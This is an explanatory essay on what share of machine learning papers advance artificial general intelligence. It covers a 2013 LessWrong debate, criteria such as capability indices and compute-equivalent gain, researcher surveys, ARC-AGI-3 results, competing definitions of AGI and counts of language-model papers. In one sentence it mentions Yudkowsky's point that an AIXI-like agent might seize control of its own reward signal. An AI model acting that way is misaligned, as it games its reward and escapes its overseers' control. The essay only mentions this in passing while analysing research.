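# How much machine learning research advances artificial general intelligence, and how to estimate the share

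## Who said that most machine learning research is irrelevant to AGI, and who disagreed?

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which people build programs by fitting them to data instead of writing every rule by hand. Examples include spam filters that adjust to emails marked as junk and the large language models behind today's chatbots. Researchers publish tens of thousands of papers on machine learning each year. Some researchers hope to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people, though definitions differ. Many more work on narrow AI, meaning a system or method for one task or domain, such as reading X-rays. People who expect AGI disagree about how many of each year's machine learning papers bring it closer, partly because they sometimes interpret the question differently.

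A typical machine learning paper proposes a change and reports a test of it. The change may be a new network architecture, a different training recipe, a dataset, or a new application of a known method, such as to hospital records. The researchers run their system and a few older ones on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and compare the scores. Often they also remove parts of the method one at a time to see which part produced the gain. These tests don't establish whether the gain would hold in a larger model or on a different kind of task. Other papers contain only theorems or a survey.

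Most current work concerns neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turns an input such as an image or text into an output. Training begins with random parameters. The training program runs the network on some examples and computes the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the correct ones. It then uses calculus to find which way to move each parameter to reduce the loss, moves them all a small step, and repeats this with the next examples. The formula for each step is θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the parameters, L is the loss and η sets the size of the step.

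A language model's training examples are text, and its task is to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The value of −ln *p* is 0.69 when *p* is 0.5 and 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. Pretraining is the first, large training run on general data. Post-training is the later training that shapes the model's behaviour and skills, for instance with worked examples or rewards for correct answers.

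Training a model takes compute, the amount of calculation, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 10 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of text needs roughly 6 × 10²² FLOP. A new model may beat an old one because it was trained with more compute, more or better data, or a different method. Many papers offer only a change of method, so how fast models improve doesn't by itself show how much those papers contributed.

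### Complaints before 2013

Some leading AI researchers have long suspected that their field had set general intelligence aside. John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, complained in *From Here to Human-Level AI*, first a conference paper in 1996, that slow progress and the demand to exploit existing results had led many researchers to redefine AI so that human-level performance was no longer the goal. He thought they had settled for problems in which the programmer decides beforehand which facts matter, whereas common sense has to work when nobody has done so. Nils Nilsson, another pioneer, made a similar complaint in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005). He wanted general systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, instead of a special-purpose program for each. Both men had known their colleagues for a long time and objected mainly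 to their aims.

People with less expertise had a similar argument on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and the risks of advanced AI, while discussing a possible arms race to build AGI. One participant estimated that AI-related fields had perhaps 10,000 researchers and that all the work ever done in them came to about 150,000 person-years. Another replied that AI-related fields are very different from AGI-related ones, and that machine learning overlaps little with AGI theory such as AIXI. AIXI is a mathematical recipe for an ideal agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, and no real computer could run it. A third participant suspected the opposite, that AIXI was an interesting thought experiment of little practical value, while machine learning kept producing general ways to learn and reason.

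The most concrete point came from someone who claimed only undergraduate-level knowledge and a little industry experience. They wrote that even when a project used a clever new kind of network, most of the work went into specialised preprocessing that simplified the inputs for that one task, and none of that work would help with a different class of inputs. Others answered that the general theory would carry over even where the applications did not, and one mentioned a recent paper that had used a single strategy both to understand images and to parse sentences. The point about preprocessing was fair for its time but has dated badly, because networks now learn from raw text and pixels much of what engineers then coded by hand.

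### The exchange of June 2013

The sentence that people still argue about comes from a LessWrong thread on a draft of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), which has almost nothing to do with machine learning. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on making advanced AI safe, had posted the draft. The paper models an AI that builds a successor much like itself, but only if it can prove that the successor will act well. Löb's theorem, which is related to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, implies that a consistent formal system cannot prove, for every statement, that if it has a proof of the statement then the statement is true. An AI that trusts only proof therefore has trouble trusting a successor that reasons by the same rules.

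Jonah Sinick, a mathematician who said he had no acquaintance with AI problems, doubted that the paper's model had anything to do with the AI people would really build. He could also think of a self-improving AI as a chess program that tunes its own weights, or by analogy with the Chinese economy, and he suspected there were something like 10¹⁰ other models, each about as likely as the paper's. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's research fellow and the paper's main defender in the thread, answered that by the same reasoning sixty years of AI research could not have produced anything useful, since every program differs from every other. He said the ideas behind programs generalise, and asked whether Sinick believed AI had made no progress at all.

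Sinick listed chess programs, search auto-completion, machine translation, driverless cars and speech recognition, and said his impression was that together they had made only a little progress on the problem of general intelligence. When Yudkowsky asked where he had got this impression, Sinick named three machine learning graduate students at different elite universities, and Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist with many AI colleagues at MIT.

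One of the students then joined the discussion. He was probably Jacob Steinhardt, since other commenters call him Jacob and MIRI (2014), in its notes on a strategy conversation held that October, lists Jacob Steinhardt as a graduate student in computer science at Stanford. He thought that "zero progress" went too far, but described most work in machine learning as "neither relevant to, nor trying to be relevant to, AGI". He added that he had talked to both Sinick and Yudkowsky in person and saw no real disagreement among the three of them on that point. The person who replied, almost certainly Yudkowsky, began by agreeing that the typical machine learning paper is not AGI progress, and wrote that "a tiny fraction of such papers being AGI progress suffices".

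Somebody, probably Sinick, then asked for the names of some papers that did constitute AGI progress, and said that the question was not rhetorical. Nobody in the thread answered it. The same comment went on to ask whether an AI could modify itself forever if the chance of disaster shrank at each step (0.01, then 0.001, and so on, which adds up to little more than 1 per cent), and the people who replied discussed those probabilities.

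Yudkowsky came close to an answer elsewhere in the discussion. He called Judea Pearl's book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* obviously important conceptual progress. He also considered AIXI conceptual progress on AGI because it let critics like him state formally what was wrong with it, for example that such an agent might seize control of its own reward signal. Pearl's book is a textbook-length treatment of reasoning under uncertainty, and AIXI is an uncomputable ideal. Neither resembles a typical benchmark paper or helps identify which 2013 conference papers advanced AGI. No one in the thread tried to identify those papers, so the discussion doesn't show whether anyone could have at the time.

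### A dissent that was milder than it looks

The student's sentence drew one objection, from a commenter whom the student calls a complexity theorist. The commenter, probably Paul Christiano, had helped to refine the research behind *Tiling Agents* at a MIRI workshop. He thought that even fairly narrow progress on learning was likely to be relevant to AGI. He granted that machine learning might not matter much more than optimisation, learning theory, type theory or perhaps a dozen other fields, but he found it implausible that machine learning research was not bringing AGI closer in expectation.

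Sinick pressed him, saying that the impressive applications so far, as he understood them, combined brute-force computation with algorithms that people had designed for one task. He compared this to proving famous theorems one at a time. Work on one theorem may turn up structures that help a little with another, but a method that could prove all of them would be a different sort of achievement. The complexity theorist thought that even algorithms were not as isolated by task as Sinick suggested. He said that a single procedure gave the best known approximations for a whole class of constraint problems, where the goal is to break as few conditions as possible. He argued that someone could call that class "just another narrow task", but could then keep saying so all the way up to human intelligence.

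The student who had called most machine learning research irrelevant to AGI agreed with the complexity theorist that its algorithms were not all specific to one domain. The student wrote that his office-mate was building a parser for the meaning of ordinary language without having taken a single linguistics class. In his view, the methods people used were fairly general, even though each task needed its own tuning.

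Yudkowsky and Sinick eventually agreed on a summary of their disagreement. Yudkowsky first described Sinick as believing that AI had made no progress on AGI in sixty years. Sinick changed this to say that there had not been enough progress for there to be a known research programme with a reasonable chance of success. He also said, much as the complexity theorist had, that he was highly confident some recent advances in narrow AI would contribute to AGI, if it ever came, though not necessarily in a way that anyone could foresee.

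### Aim, contribution, expectation and the share required

Four claims run together in this exchange, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

One of the claims is about what researchers are trying to do. The student asserted that most were not trying to be relevant to AGI, and McCarthy and Nilsson had complained of much the same thing. A reader could check this by asking researchers or reading their stated aims, but nobody in the thread had done so. It is also the claim most likely to go out of date. In a position paper for one of the field's main conferences, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that a widespread emphasis on AGI now threatens researchers' ability to give well-motivated answers about what their work is for. Their worry is the opposite of McCarthy's, but it does not establish how many papers have AGI as their goal, because a field can talk a great deal about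 AGI while most of its papers are about something else.

A paper can contribute to AGI even if its author didn't intend it to. The student's office-mate, for example, may have wanted only a good parser and still have found a method that a more general system later needed. The student and Yudkowsky agreed that the typical paper contributes little. But Yudkowsky also said that the field as a whole had made good progress and knew far more about cognition than in 1955, while Sinick thought it had made only a small dent. These views conflict less than their tone suggests, because a field can advance even if its typical paper adds little. They also depend on what counts as a step toward AGI, which the speakers never defined. Yudkowsky's examples suggest that he was looking for ideas that clarify the problem, while Sinick was looking for a research programme that might succeed.

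The complexity theorist's claim was about the expected contribution of a paper, the average over possible outcomes weighted by their probability, rather than its actual contribution. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 papers appear in a year and that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing something that the builders of AGI will use. On average, ten papers will be useful and 9,990 will contribute nothing, so the student is right about most papers. But before anyone knows which papers will be useful, each has a positive expected contribution, so the complexity theorist is also right. His claim is hard to deny but weak, because by his own account type theory might pass the same test about as well, and a positive expected contribution can be too small to be worth anyone's attention.

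Only Yudkowsky made a claim about the share of papers that AGI requires, which was that a tiny fraction is enough. If he is right, the low relevance of the rest is not evidence that AGI is far off. In the invented example, the question would be whether ten useful papers a year are enough. He did not say how tiny the fraction was or for how many years it had to hold, and he gave no argument for the claim. He made it in passing, at the start of a comment about something else.

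The exchange is weak evidence about the real share. The student reported an impression from inside the field, and Sinick passed on the impressions of other scientists, few of whom, he said, knew the subject. Aaronson's opinion depended partly on when he expected AI to arrive. A commenter who had corresponded with him reported that Aaronson thought AI was probably centuries away, and that he would almost certainly see the most pressing tasks differently if he gave significant weight to AI arriving within a few decades. Someone who expects AGI to take centuries has little reason to regard current papers as steps toward it, whatever they contain.

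The remaining disagreement was about safety research. Sinick expected that nobody could know what the first AGI would look like without a lot of experimentation, and he wanted to wait until the design was clearer before working on its safety. Yudkowsky thought a first formal attempt was worth making even on a model that was certainly wrong in its details. He didn't think much of neural networks as a guide, and in the same thread he scorned popular books that celebrated their "wonderful chaos". MIRI soon hedged against his view. Its 2016 talk *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* introduced a new project on the premise that future AGI systems might plausibly share many qualities with the machine learning systems of the day. If so, some of the papers that the 2013 commenters had dismissed as irrelevant were the best available evidence of what an AGI would be like.

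## What would make a paper a step toward AGI?

Answering Sinick's 2013 question about which papers were AGI progress requires a criterion. People in this debate use at least five, often without saying which. A paper might count because its authors aim at general intelligence, because its method makes a system better at many unrelated tasks, or because the method reduces the compute needed for a given level of performance. It might also count because the developers of leading models (general-purpose models at or near the best performance of their time) use it, or because AGI would come later without it. A paper can easily meet only some of these criteria.

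### The authors' aim

McCarthy and Nilsson judged their colleagues mostly by what they were trying to do. This test is practical because a reader can apply it from a paper's introduction on the day the paper appears, without waiting ten years to see what came of it. A better reason to use it is that some parts of general intelligence have no obvious customer, and people who care only about a particular application may never work on them. McCarthy thought common sense was one of these parts.

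There is little evidence about researchers' aims. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in which 77% of respondents put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly, while 23% preferred the direct pursuit. These answers are opinions about priorities, and a respondent who favors pursuing AGI directly may still work on something else, such as hospital records.

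A paper's aim is a poor guide to what it contributes. The Transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models, began in 2017 as a system for machine translation. Conversely, a paper whose stated goal is general intelligence may contain nothing that anyone later uses. Authors also have more reason to state that goal when the term attracts money. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call it a "goal lottery" when incentives or luck lead a field to adopt goals with little scientific merit.

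### General capability

A second approach ignores a paper's authors and counts the paper if its method makes a system better at many largely unrelated tasks. This requires a way to combine many test scores into a single number. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) provides one, although its purpose was to find out whether benchmarks that supposedly measure safety really measure capability.

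They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve benchmarks, which included mathematics problems, medical questions and common-sense puzzles. They did the same for 27 base models, which have had pretraining but little or no post-training. The scores formed a table, *B*, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescaled every column to mean 0 and variance 1 so that a benchmark with widely spread scores would not outweigh the others.

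They then applied principal component analysis, which treats each model as a point in a space with twelve axes, one per benchmark. The first principal component, PC₁, is the direction in which the points spread out most. A model's capabilities score is its position along that direction, (*B* · PC₁)ᵢ for model *i*. This is the sum of the model's twelve rescaled results, each multiplied by that benchmark's weight in the component. Among the chat models whose scores they list, Mixtral 8x22B Instruct scored 4.85 and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat scored −7.56.

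A single number leaves out less when the benchmarks agree more closely. If every pair of *b* benchmarks has the same correlation *r*, and *r* isn't negative, the first component accounts for (1 + (*b* − 1)*r*)/*b* of the variance. For two unrelated benchmarks that is half, so the component captures no more than either test alone. For two benchmarks that correlate at 0.6 it is 80%. Ren and colleagues found a mean correlation of 0.675 among their benchmarks for chat models. The formula gives about 70% for twelve benchmarks with that correlation, and they measured 70.8% (78.3% for base models). So models that do well on one of these tests mostly do well on the others, and one number keeps most of the information.

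A tester would judge a paper this way by training the same model with and without the new method, using equal compute, and comparing the capabilities scores. Of the five criteria, this one is closest to the ordinary meaning of "general", but it might count some safety research as capabilities research. For example, developers have used MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational questions with answers graded by a language model, to test alignment with what people want. Ren and colleagues found that MT-Bench results have a 78.7% correlation with the capabilities score, so a method that improves them might also raise that score. Only a direct test could settle that, because a correlation across models doesn't show how a particular method affects a given model.

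Because the component summarises how existing models differ, it cannot capture an ability that all of them lack. If every model scores zero on a memory test, the scores have no variance and the test drops out of the analysis. The first paper to solve the problem would look irrelevant until someone redid the analysis with the new model included. A theorem or a promising idea tested only on a toy problem would not count either, because neither comes with a model to run on the twelve benchmarks. The component is also limited to language, which is all the benchmarks test.

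### Compute-equivalent gain

Many papers claim to get the same result with less compute. The compute-equivalent gain measures this reduction. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a function *f*(*C*) such that training by the new method with compute *C*/*f*(*C*) matches the performance of the old method with compute *C*. Suppose the old method needs 10²⁰ FLOP to reach a certain loss and the new one needs half that, 5 × 10¹⁹. Then *f*(10²⁰) = 10²⁰ ÷ (5 × 10¹⁹) = 2.

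They write *f* as a function of *C* because the gain can change with scale. No language model can predict text perfectly, so the loss has a floor. Above the floor, the loss tends to fall as a power of compute. Call the excess loss *aC*^(−α) for the old method and *a*′*C*^(−α′) for the new one. The new method gets only *C*/*f*, so the two match when *a*′(*C*/*f*)^(−α′) = *aC*^(−α). Solving for *f* gives

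*f*(*C*) = (*a*/*a*′)^(1/α′) · *C*^(1 − α/α′).

If the two exponents are equal, *C* disappears and the gain is the same at every scale. If, for illustration, α is 0.08 and α′ is 0.10, the gain grows as *C*^0.2, so a gain of 2 at 10²⁰ FLOP becomes a gain of 20 at 10²⁵. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared the Transformer with an older design, the LSTM. The Transformer's measured advantage rose from 7.9 to 29 when they lowered the target loss. A researcher who tests a method at only one small scale cannot tell whether the gain will grow, stay the same or shrink.

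This criterion is attractive because an experiment can settle it and because it puts quite different inventions on one scale. A new optimiser (the rule that sets each training step) and a new network design can both have a gain of 1.5. But *f* depends on what "performance" means and on which old method the tester picks for comparison. A network for reading scans may have a gain of 10 on scans and no effect on anything else, so the measure is relevant to AGI only when the performance is general.

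This measure works worst for papers that do something new. If the old method could not reach the new performance with any amount of compute, *f* has no finite value. If a paper improves how people use a model after training, for instance by letting it keep notes, the training compute doesn't change and the gain is 1.

### Adoption by leading models

Another test is whether the developers of leading models use the method. They lose a lot of money if a method that looked good in a paper fails at scale, so their decision to use it is a kind of replication by people with no stake in the original claim. This test also counts work that everybody needs but that wins no benchmark, such as a more stable way to start a training run.

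The adoption test assumes that developers choose well. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for dividing a compute budget between a larger model and more training text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and text should grow in equal proportion, which meant training large models on far more text than the earlier rule recommended. Gundlach and colleagues treat the switch as an efficiency gain, which implies that anyone who followed the earlier rule at large scale wasted compute, though they caution that it is unclear which developers did. If many did, the mistaken rule would have passed the test as easily as the corrected one.

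Companies also keep many of their methods secret, so outsiders can apply the criterion only in part. And some papers help without anyone adopting them. A careful report that an attractive idea doesn't work can save other teams from trying it, even though it will leave no trace in a finished model.

### Whether AGI would come later without it

People who worry about AGI, or who want it soon, care mainly about when it arrives, so they would naturally measure a paper by how much it changes the expected date of AGI.

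Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute budgets of notable models grow by a factor of 4.1 a year, so a method with a gain of 4 is equivalent to about one year of growth if nobody else would have found it. But suppose another team would have published the same method six months later. If AGI is still ten years away, everyone would have the method long before then either way, and the paper would change the date of AGI only through work that people did sooner because of it. A method with a large gain can therefore have a tiny effect on when AGI arrives.

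Suppose two teams publish the same discovery in the same week, and AGI could not come without it. Removing either paper alone would change nothing, so by this criterion neither counts. The contributions of individual papers therefore don't add up to the contribution of the field. A paper can also score for reasons unrelated to its technical content, such as persuading an investor, and it scores negatively if it leads many people to pursue an approach that fails. Nobody can rerun history without a given paper, so this criterion usually yields estimates and arguments rather than measurements.

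### Four papers

The table applies the criteria to four invented papers of familiar kinds. One describes a way to speed up attention, the step in which a Transformer compares each token with the others. Another describes a new image generator, and a third describes a network that outlines tumours in scans. The last is an interpretability study, which examines what the parts of a trained network do.

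| Criterion | Faster attention algorithm | Image generator | Tumour-segmentation network | Interpretability study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors aim at AGI | Seldom; most want cheaper training | Sometimes | No | Seldom; most want understanding or safety |
| Raises general capability | Only if developers spend the savings on a better model | Not on language benchmarks | No | Not directly |
| Compute-equivalent gain | 1 in FLOP, above 1 in chip time | On images only | On scans only | None |
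| Leading models adopt it | Likely if it works | Possible in models that make images | Very unlikely | Possible, for checking or repairing models |
| AGI later without it | A little, unless a rival was close | Depends on the route to AGI | Almost certainly not | Hard to say |

Whether the attention paper counts as a step toward AGI can depend on the unit used to measure compute. Suppose its new algorithm makes the same comparisons between parts of a text as ordinary attention but moves less data in and out of the chip's memory. Training finishes sooner, but the number of arithmetic operations is unchanged, so the compute-equivalent gain in FLOP is 1. Read literally, the criterion would exclude a paper that developers would want. Counting chip-hours or money instead of FLOP would fix this.

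The tumour network fails almost every test, and that is surely the right result for most papers like it. But some designs prove useful outside the field they were made for. U-Net, a 2015 network for segmenting biomedical images, later became the core of Stable Diffusion and other image generators. Excluding all medical-imaging papers would miss U-Net, while including them all would count thousands of papers that don't contribute in order to catch a few that do.

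The interpretability study is the hardest to classify. A finding about how networks store facts might help only a safety team, or it might lead to a better network. Ren and colleagues found it difficult to predict which safety benchmarks would be unrelated to general capability, and they distrust verbal arguments about this. Their evidence concerns benchmarks, and applying it to whole papers would be a stretch, but it is a reason not to record a confident "no".

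### If scaled language models are enough, and if they aren't

Several entries in the table depend on what people will build AGI from. If language models can become AGI through training with more compute and data, the relevant papers are those that make such models better or cheaper. If language models fall short, the relevant papers are in other lines of research or haven't been written yet, and counting adopted methods would measure progress on methods that don't lead to AGI.

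Researchers neglected deep neural networks for decades, as Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recall, while industry invested in expert systems, which are programs made of hand-written rules. Someone who judged papers in the 1980s by what industry adopted would have discarded much of the work that later prevailed.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and the best-known doubter of scaling, told the news agency AFP early in 2025 that scaling up large language models would not be enough to produce human-level AI (Fortune, 2025). Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who did much to establish scaling, told Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that an age of scaling was giving way to another age of research, and that current models generalise much worse than people do. His view is perhaps stronger evidence than LeCun's, because his own record gives him good reason to believe in scaling.

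One argument for their side comes from the scaling laws. *Position* (2026), which argues for systems of cooperating AI agents as a route to AGI, accepts that scaling works but describes its shrinking returns as an inevitable bottleneck. If excess loss falls as *C*^(−0.10), the invented exponent from above, halving it takes 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times the compute. That is a steep increase, but it proves less than it seems to, because a small fall in loss can go with a large improvement on particular tasks.

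Another argument is about how machines learn. In a chapter on embodied AI, the study of agents that act in the physical world, AAAI (2025) argues that an agent that only reads text or watches video typically learns which things occur together, while one that acts can test and revise its beliefs about causes. If learning by acting is what AI still needs to reach AGI, the relevant papers are about robots and simulated worlds. The chapter does not claim that a body is strictly necessary.

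The AAAI survey is the doubters' favourite evidence. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported this as a verdict on scaling up large language models. The respondents' doubt was broader, since it covered every current approach, but it was only about scaling. A researcher who expects AGI to come from today's language models plus several new training methods could truthfully answer "unlikely". That researcher believes more papers are needed, and may well expect them to be about language models.

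The AAAI survey had 475 respondents, 67% of them mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. They could choose which themes to answer, and slightly over 55% answered on reasoning and 31% on embodied AI, so the 76% may come from a self-selected part of the sample. On reasoning, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level performance would have to be symbolic, which means based on explicit rules and logic. People with that view would look for the relevant papers in a different part of the literature.

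Researchers can doubt that scaling will lead to AGI and still expect research to get there. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 51% of surveyed AI researchers thought AI research would inevitably lead to AGI, while 24% disagreed. This is probably the survey of more than 4,000 researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, since the other figures match. The question didn't include a date. This survey and the one on scaling used different samples, but together they suggest a common view in the field that AGI is coming and that current methods are incomplete.

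All of these answers date from 2024 or early 2025, and the case for language models has become much stronger since then. Even in 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig wrote that large language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI, a claim that *Position* quotes and disputes. The best newer evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, which places a system in unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules it must discover by acting. This is close to the kind of learning that sceptics said was missing.

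In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark. Astra used the standard harness, the software that passes observations and actions between the model and the game. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% with the same harness, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Astra also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize observed that it turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for keeping track of them. This gives some support to the view that AGI needs symbolic models of the world, although the symbols appeared inside a language model rather than a rival kind of system.

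Still, the jump from 7.8% to 62.7% supports the language-model route more than it supports scaling alone, because more compute, different training and better data could each have contributed. Some of the headline result also came from outside the model. Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the same effect in GPT-5.6 Sol two months earlier. A paper on how to condense a model's history would have a compute-equivalent gain of 1 because it doesn't change training, yet work of that kind tripled a score on one of the hardest tests available.

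TNW reported that ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI, and that its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence for that was lacking. Games with discoverable rules leave many abilities untested, including anything that a person learns over months. But they were a fair test of one specific doubt, and the doubters' prediction did badly. The evidence of 2026 best fits the view that language models are at least a large part of the route to AGI, and that much of the progress still comes from new methods, both in training and in the software around the model.

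A reader who is unsure which route leads to AGI can average over the possibilities. If 5% of papers would count if language models are the route, 1% would count if they aren't, and the probability that they are is 0.7, the expected share is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 1% = 3.8%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a disagreement about the route alone can change the answer by a factor of five. The two cases also overlap, because a language model that never becomes AGI could still help researchers find whatever does, and the papers that improved it would then have contributed.

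### Is AGI too contested to measure?

Each criterion depends on people knowing roughly what AGI is. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues deny that people do, and decline to define it themselves. They argue that the shared word creates an illusion of consensus among people who want different things.

The word "general" alone has many meanings in machine learning, and one list has eight. A system might be general because it performs many tasks, because people can train it for any task, or because it handles data unlike its training data. One paper might improve a single model's scores on fifty familiar tasks, while another helps a network learn any one new task from few examples. Each makes progress toward one kind of generality but may contribute nothing to another.

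They also argue that choosing a definition of AGI involves a value judgment about which abilities matter, and that researchers too often present the choice as purely technical. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. By that standard, a better robot hand for warehouses could be a step toward AGI, while a system that understood poetry might not be. Vague goals also make bad experiments easier. If researchers don't say beforehand what result would support a claim about general intelligence, they can present almost any improvement as evidence for it.

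Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, also complain that the meaning of AGI keeps shifting, and they propose a fixed definition, an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They base the details on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from over a century of test results. They divide intelligence into ten domains worth 10 points each: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each domain contains specific tasks that anyone can try on a model by hand. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%.

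A scale like this lets people check how much a paper contributes by counting the points its method adds. Some of the results go against what is fashionable in research. GPT-5 already had all 10 points for mathematics, so a method that helped its successors prove new theorems would add nothing. Both models had 0 out of 10 for storing long-term memories, so a method that let a model remember last week's conversations could add up to 10. A better image generator could add part of the 3 points for producing pictures and videos. The robot hand would add none, because Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skills and say explicitly that they are measuring human-level minds, not effects on the economy.

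*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to adding up the domain scores, because high scores in some domains can hide the complete absence of another. A system with full marks in nine domains and no lasting memory would score 90% by that method. With a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, it would score 0. A paper that supplied the missing memory would add 10 points under the sum, the same as completing any other domain, but under the geometric mean no other advance would count until that paper was written.

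*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) compares several definitions of AGI and credits this one with fixing its domains in advance, so that a company cannot drop the ones its model fails. But it notes that the definition tests breadth across domains without requiring a system to transfer what it knows to new conditions. It also says it is unclear whether a system that performs only when prompted should count.

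These faults can be identified only because the definition is written down. Hendrycks and colleagues have answered the charge that nobody can say what would count as progress. They have not shown that AI research ought to pursue human test performance, divided into ten equal parts, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' argument about values still stands. But counting papers does not require agreement on a goal. Someone who thinks AGI is a bad thing to aim for can still ask how many of last year's papers would raise a given score, as long as the score is specified.

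## How many papers are about general-purpose AI?

The easiest way to estimate the share is to sort papers by topic, without running experiments. Someone picks a set of papers, such as everything one conference accepted in a year, and writes a rule for which ones count. They then apply the rule to each title and abstract and divide the number that pass by the total. People can read a few thousand abstracts, but for a hundred thousand they need keywords or a language model. Recent counts are mostly of papers about large language models, the most general systems built so far.

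### Counting papers on language models

*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) covered 80,814 papers from five leading conferences between 2017 and 2025. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR take all kinds of machine learning papers, CVPR is about computer vision, and ACL is about natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. Software picked out each paper's main phrases and merged variants into standard labels. In 2025, 1,296 of 19,800 papers, or 6.5%, had the label "large language models". Counting every paper with a keyword that contained "language model" instead nearly tripled the total to 3,720, or 18.8%.

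Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits*, used a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to identify papers related to large language models. They gave it a definition of such papers and the titles and abstracts of 168,331 papers from 77 computer science conferences. It classified 16,193 of them as related, including 7,109 from 2024. They don't report checking its classifications against human ones.

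Kostikova, Wang and colleagues (2025) were more careful in *LLLMs*. They collected 245,835 papers, most of them from four sections of arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, and the rest from ICLR and leading NLP conferences. They first discarded papers that contained none of 90 keywords, then had a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, rate how much each of the remaining 64,110 abstracts discussed the limitations of language models. They counted an abstract as related to language models if it mentioned them at all.

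| Count | Papers | Rule | Share on language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khanbayov and Kurban | Five conferences, 2025 | Label "large language models" | 6.5% |
| Khanbayov and Kurban | Five conferences, 2025 | Any keyword with "language model" | 18.8% |
| Xia and colleagues | Machine learning conferences, 2024 | A small model's judgement | About 20% |
| Xia and colleagues | NLP conferences, 2024 | A small model's judgement | Over 60% |
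| Kostikova and colleagues | Four arXiv sections, late 2024 | Keyword, then any mention | Over 30% |
| Kostikova and colleagues | NLP conferences and ICLR, late 2024 | Keyword, then any mention | Over 75% |

The results for ACL show how much the rule matters. Khanbayov and Kurban gave the label "large language models" to 447 of ACL's 4,547 papers in 2025, just under 10%, although the other two teams had put NLP conferences above 60% the year before. The low figure is more likely a result of their method than of a decline in language model research at ACL. They kept "LLM" and "large language models" as separate labels when they looked at a single conference, and their software kept only a few phrases per paper.

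The choice of papers matters about as much. Kostikova and colleagues found that papers on language models made up around 80% of arXiv's section on language by early 2025, but less than 20% of its sections on machine learning and on vision. The best estimate is that between a fifth and a third of general machine learning papers had something to do with language models by the end of 2024, under a generous rule for what counts. The share has probably risen since.

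Using different categories can even change which topic ranks first. *The New Map of Frontier AI Research at NeurIPS 2025* (Praas, Balland and colleagues, 2025) analysed every paper that NeurIPS accepted in 2024 and 2025, and found that reinforcement learning and robotics was the largest and fastest-growing field. In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards for what it does. Khanbayov and Kurban found that language models overtook reinforcement learning in 2024, though across five conferences rather than at NeurIPS alone. Many papers now use rewards to train language models, and these could be counted under either topic.

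### Stated aims

Abeba Birhane and her colleagues studied the values that machine learning papers promote rather than their topics. For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), which Birhane also describes in her thesis *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), they marked each value promoted in 100 of the most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, covering more than 3,500 sentences. According to *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022), which summarises a 2021 preprint of the study, performance appeared in 87% of the papers, and generalisation, efficiency and novelty were also common.

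"Generalisation" usually means that a system works on new examples of the kind it trained on. Even a spam filter has to do this, so the word shouldn't be read here as an interest in general intelligence. Birhane and her colleagues deliberately chose highly cited papers because these shape what the field values, so their percentages don't describe the typical paper.

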